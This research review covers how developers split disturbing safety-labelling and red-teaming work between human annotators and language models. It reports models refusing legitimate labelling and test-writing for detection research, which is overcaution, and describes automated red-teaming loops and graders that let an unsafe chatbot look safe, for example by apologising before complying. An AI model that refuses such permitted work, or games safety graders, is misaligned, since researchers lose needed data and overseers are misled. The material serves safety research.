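If the developer gives each person one category at random, their total dislike averages 7.3. Giving self-harm to A, hate speech to B and sexual violence to C lowers it to 3. Matching people to categories in this way helps less when everyone dislikes the same one. People also have to believe that they won't lose work by answering honestly, so someone other than their manager should collect the ratings. That person should collect them again from time to time.

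The drawback is that the people who mind a category least would supply all its labels. To keep other views in the data, the developer could ask annotators who are reluctant but willing to label a small random share of the items, and leave out anyone who has refused. Because the developer sets these shares, it knows each annotator's chance of receiving an item and can weight each label by the inverse of that chance, a method called inverse propensity weighting. If a willing annotator has a 50% chance of receiving an item and a reluctant one has a 10% chance, the reluctant one's label counts five times as much. A few hasty answers could then have a large effect, so the method needs more than a handful of reluctant annotators.

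The opposite approach is to use a small specialist team, as the *PLLuM* project did when it gave controversial and toxic prompts to annotators with extra training. A developer can afford to train and support six people much better than 60, and fewer people see the material. But each of the six would have to produce 500 of the 3,000 self-harm labels. Their shared habits would shape the whole category, and two resignations would remove a third of the team. A specialist team therefore suits material that requires expertise or legal permission better than questions on which ordinary people reasonably disagree. For those questions, the developer could have specialists remove the most graphic items and a larger group judge the rest.

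### The dispute over free opt-out

People who support a free opt-out argue that nobody should have to read about child abuse to keep a job. They can also argue that unwilling annotators may produce poor labels, like the contractor who told Cox about giving random or deliberately bad answers. That case makes it plausible that some people work carelessly when they don't want to be there, though it isn't a test of compulsion in safety labelling.

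The objection to letting annotators opt out freely is that it may leave a category with few labels, from a narrow range of people. Those who opt out may include the people who know the harm best, and without their labels a developer may build a model that serves them badly. The objection concerns the people the model is meant to protect as well as the quality of the data, so an appeal to workers' rights does not fully answer it.

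The earlier example of 100 raters lets us compare the two risks. The 40 sensitive raters would call 80% of the items harmful. If they all opt out, the group's rate falls from 62% to 50%. Suppose instead that the developer makes them stay, and they click "not harmful" without reading on a quarter of the items. The rate is then 54%, which is closer to the original 62%. Making them stay distorts the rate more than letting them opt out only if they click "not harmful" without reading on more than about 38% of the items.

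But the average makes compulsion look better than it is, because each of those clicks attaches a false label to a particular post. A developer that lets annotators opt out can see that it has lost 40 people, while one that compels them to stay gets a full set of labels but can't easily tell which ones are honest. The evidence doesn't show which policy produces better labels, and forcing people to read disturbing material to find out would be hard to justify.

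The case for letting people refuse doesn't depend on the answer. A developer can respect refusals and treat the loss of coverage as a separate problem, by recruiting more widely and paying for shorter shifts. It could also offer softened versions to people who refuse the originals. Softening seems to lower severity ratings, so the developer would need to have some willing annotators rate each version, then estimate the difference before combining the labels.

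## Giving the disliked work to models

A developer can also have a language model do some of the labelling and red-teaming that people dislike. A model can label a million posts about self-harm so that annotators don't have to read them all, and it can write test prompts on subjects that many red-teamers avoid. But models refuse some of this work too, and their labels can reproduce gaps in the human labels they learned from. None of the studies cited here measures how much safety labelling models already do at large AI companies.

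### From a written policy to a label

People first write a policy that defines each harm category and explains how to treat borderline cases. The developer then sends the model an item with the policy and asks for a label. For example, in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) showed six models a question and a chatbot's reply, then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply was safe and whether it contained a warning. Other developers ask for a score from 0 to 100 and count items above a chosen cut-off as harmful.

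Before relying on the model, the developer compares its labels with people's labels on a small reference set. If the labels differ too often, people rewrite the policy or try another model. Once the labels match well enough, the model labels everything else, while people check a sample and judge disputed cases.

The reference set may require rare expertise. In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, a project on harmful posts about suicide, a doctor and a psychiatry professor labelled each post independently, and a second psychiatry professor helped settle disagreements. The annotators also pointed out posts that suggested the task description needed changing, and the researchers updated it after each phase. A model limited to the existing categories has no label for a harm outside them.

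*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples in which models disagreed because some apparently judged the user's question instead of the reply, because the policy was unclear, or because views differ on whether factual information about sex is safe. Better instructions can fix the first two problems, but people still have to decide whose view of sexual content the dataset should follow.

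### Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, people give a model a list of harms, and it writes test messages about them. The model under test replies, and another model judges whether each reply is harmful. Software keeps the messages that drew harmful replies and prompts the first model for variations on them. The developer can repeat this thousands of times for a category that hardly anyone wants to write about.

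OpenAI used a simpler form of this idea to get training examples for its content classifier. Because self-harm was rare in real prompts, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write posts about it from a template that varied details such as the narrator and the type of text. For categories that stayed rare, they generated more examples, sent them to be labelled and inspected them by hand, which improved the classifier. They also tried adding twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data, with each label taken from what the prompt had requested instead of from a person. This made the classifier worse, which suggests that using models to write more examples than people can check may do harm.

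The model that writes the tests may also refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Mini to adapt test questions to different countries and cultures. It wrote five versions of each of 50 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, which made 300 questions including the originals. For violence, self-harm and crime, it refused so often that the researchers wrote the variations themselves, and they ended up with only 56 questions. A developer could probably avoid these refusals by using a model with fewer restrictions.

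A poor grader can make a model look safer than it is. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), eight models graded a chatbot's replies to harmful requests. A human reader judged that the chatbot had fully complied in 27% of one set of replies and 28% of another. The models' figures ranged from 0% to 25%, so a developer who used the grader that reported 0% would have found no fully compliant replies. The human figures come from small weighted samples, so the gap between the human reader and the best graders may be partly chance, but the worst graders were clearly unreliable.

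### Agreement with people

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, provide a breakdown by harm category. Eleven models chose the safer of two replies or called it a tie, and the researchers compared these choices with those of trained annotators:

| Category | Pairs of replies | Agreement with people, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 1,152 | 66–78% |
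| Toxicity | 428 | 64–70% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47–73% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50–61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47–59% |

With only 108 pairs, the self-harm figures could be off by about 9 percentage points, but the gap between self-harm and child sexual abuse is larger than that. The specialists who labelled the child-abuse pairs agreed with each other 97% of the time, so those pairs probably had clearer answers, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean that models understand self-harm less well. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

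Agreement can also hide reliance on superficial cues. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put an apology at the start of a reply and changed nothing else, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic copy safer than the original. A chatbot trained on such labels might learn to apologise and then give the harmful answer.

More recent results are mixed. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models' severity scores for final replies had a correlation of 0.82 with people's, slightly above the 0.78 between people, though on only 80 examples. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports 78–87% agreement on harmful replies in mental health conversations, but a kappa of only 0.33–0.39. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on more than 60% of the conversations.

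Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models judged the safety of replies more consistently across six languages for violence than for regulated advice. But most of the replies about violence were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to judge in any language. The finding therefore may not mean that models can reliably label violent content, which is what many annotators would most like to hand over.

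In the largest of these comparisons, the model made more errors on comments that used the word "you" often. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd raters had already labelled. Haiku called 22% of them toxic, compared with 7.6% for the crowd. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. People address each other more often deep in a discussion, so Haiku's labels made discussions appear to grow more toxic as they went on, while the crowd's labels showed a slight decline.

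All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested shared this bias, although Haiku did not show it on conversations with chatbots. About a thousand human-labelled comments, fewer than one in a thousand of the total, were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. This is a strong argument for automation, because a little human labelling can correct a statistic based on many machine labels. But it doesn't correct the individual labels, and a developer who trained a classifier on them would still teach it that "you" is a sign of toxicity.

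### When the model refuses to label

Some models refuse to label hateful material even when the purpose is to detect it. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, tested nine models on 1,178 posts that combined text and an image. GPT-5 refused 261 posts (22%), while no other model refused more than 1%. GPT-5 refused 33% of the hateful posts and 15% of the rest, according to the published counts by type of post. Its missing labels are therefore not a random sample, and the same is true when human annotators skip the worst items.

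Researchers deal with refusals differently. Sun and colleagues left them out when calculating accuracy, whereas *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) counts all 144 of that model's refusals as hateful. Either choice would distort a dataset. The figures below assume that GPT-5 would label every post it accepted correctly:

| Treatment of the 261 refused posts | Posts in the dataset | Share labelled hateful |
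|---|---|---|
| People label them correctly | 1,178 | 39% |
| The developer leaves them out | 917 | 34% |
| The developer counts them all as hateful | 1,178 | 48% |

Having people label the refused posts gives the right answer, but it makes their work unusually unpleasant. About 58% of the refused posts were hateful, compared with 39% of the whole set.

Refusals can also be concentrated in particular subjects. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini's safety filter blocked about 1.1% of items overall, but 4.8% of those from searches related to nudity. Even if all the blocked nudity items were harmful, the true share of harmful items would be less than 5 percentage points above the measured share. The category figures are based on only 23 blocked items.

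Models can refuse a text because of its wording as well as its subject. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, and they almost always refused when the text contained a racial slur, even though the men were not using it as an insult. Finding themes isn't safety labelling, but a labeller that refused in the same way would leave unlabelled many accounts by people who have experienced the harm.

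A model's refusal rate can vary with how the model is used. *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, reports that gpt-oss-20B failed to give a usable answer for over 90% of items, usually returning nothing. Yet when the same model graded replies in *The Missing Compliance Class*, it agreed with the human reader more often than the other seven graders did. Sun and colleagues cut GPT-5's refusals from 261 to 77 by having it argue for and against each post being hateful before reaching a verdict. An AI company can also use an internal model that it hasn't trained to refuse, so refusals probably affect outside researchers more than large developers.

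### Whose judgement the model reproduces

A model that labels every item can still leave a perspective gap. Suppose it labels 70% of a million posts harmful, and the developer checks it by having people label a random sample. In the earlier example of 100 raters, the 64 who remained would label 57.5% of the sample harmful, so the developer would lower the estimate by 12.5 points. This corrects the model's error, but the new estimate is still 4.5 points below the 62% that the original 100 would have given, because of the raters who left.

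Checking one model against another can hide the problem further. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a safety dataset for which three models voted on whether replies were safe. The researchers chose the models and their instructions by how well the resulting labels matched those from WildGuard, an existing safety resource. If WildGuard's labels lack some people's views, models chosen to match them will probably lack those views too, and close agreement would look like a sign of quality.

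There is little direct evidence about which groups of raters current models' labels match most closely. Goyal and colleagues compared the older Perspective classifier with different groups of raters, but no study cited here does this for current models. A developer could make the comparison by having each group label the same reference set and reporting the model's agreement with each group separately.

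Automation can make a perspective gap worse, because fewer people set the standard for more labels. If five people label the reference set, replacing one of them could shift the standard that the model applies to a million posts. But a small reference set also makes it easier to involve a wider group. With five labels for each of 1,000 posts, 100 people would need to label only 50 posts each. Some people who would refuse a month of this work might accept an hour of it, though nobody seems to have tested this. The developer would also have to check that the annotators did the labelling themselves, since some of OpenAI's contractors have used AI for their rating work.

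### The people who still do the work

Gillespie and colleagues warn that automating red-teaming could make the remaining human work even less visible and divert resources from the well-being of those who do it. They doubt that companies can ever fully automate judgements about contentious and changing subjects. Even if that became possible, they argue, the people doing the work now need protection.

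Their essay gives no example of a company that cut support after automating, so this is a warning about what could happen. The warning is plausible because automation can reduce a team's total exposure to harmful posts while making each person's job worse. Suppose 100 annotators each read 1,000 posts a day, 34 of them harmful. A model then takes over the easy cases, leaving ten annotators who each read 200 disputed posts a day, half of them harmful. The team now sees 1,000 harmful posts a day instead of 3,400, but each person sees 100 instead of 34.

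If the company cuts its counselling budget in proportion to staff numbers, each annotator gets the same support as before but sees about three times as many harmful items. A budget based on the number of harmful items people see would fall much less. The company would have to count those items and the people who read them to set such a budget, and publishing the counts would let outsiders see how much human work remains.
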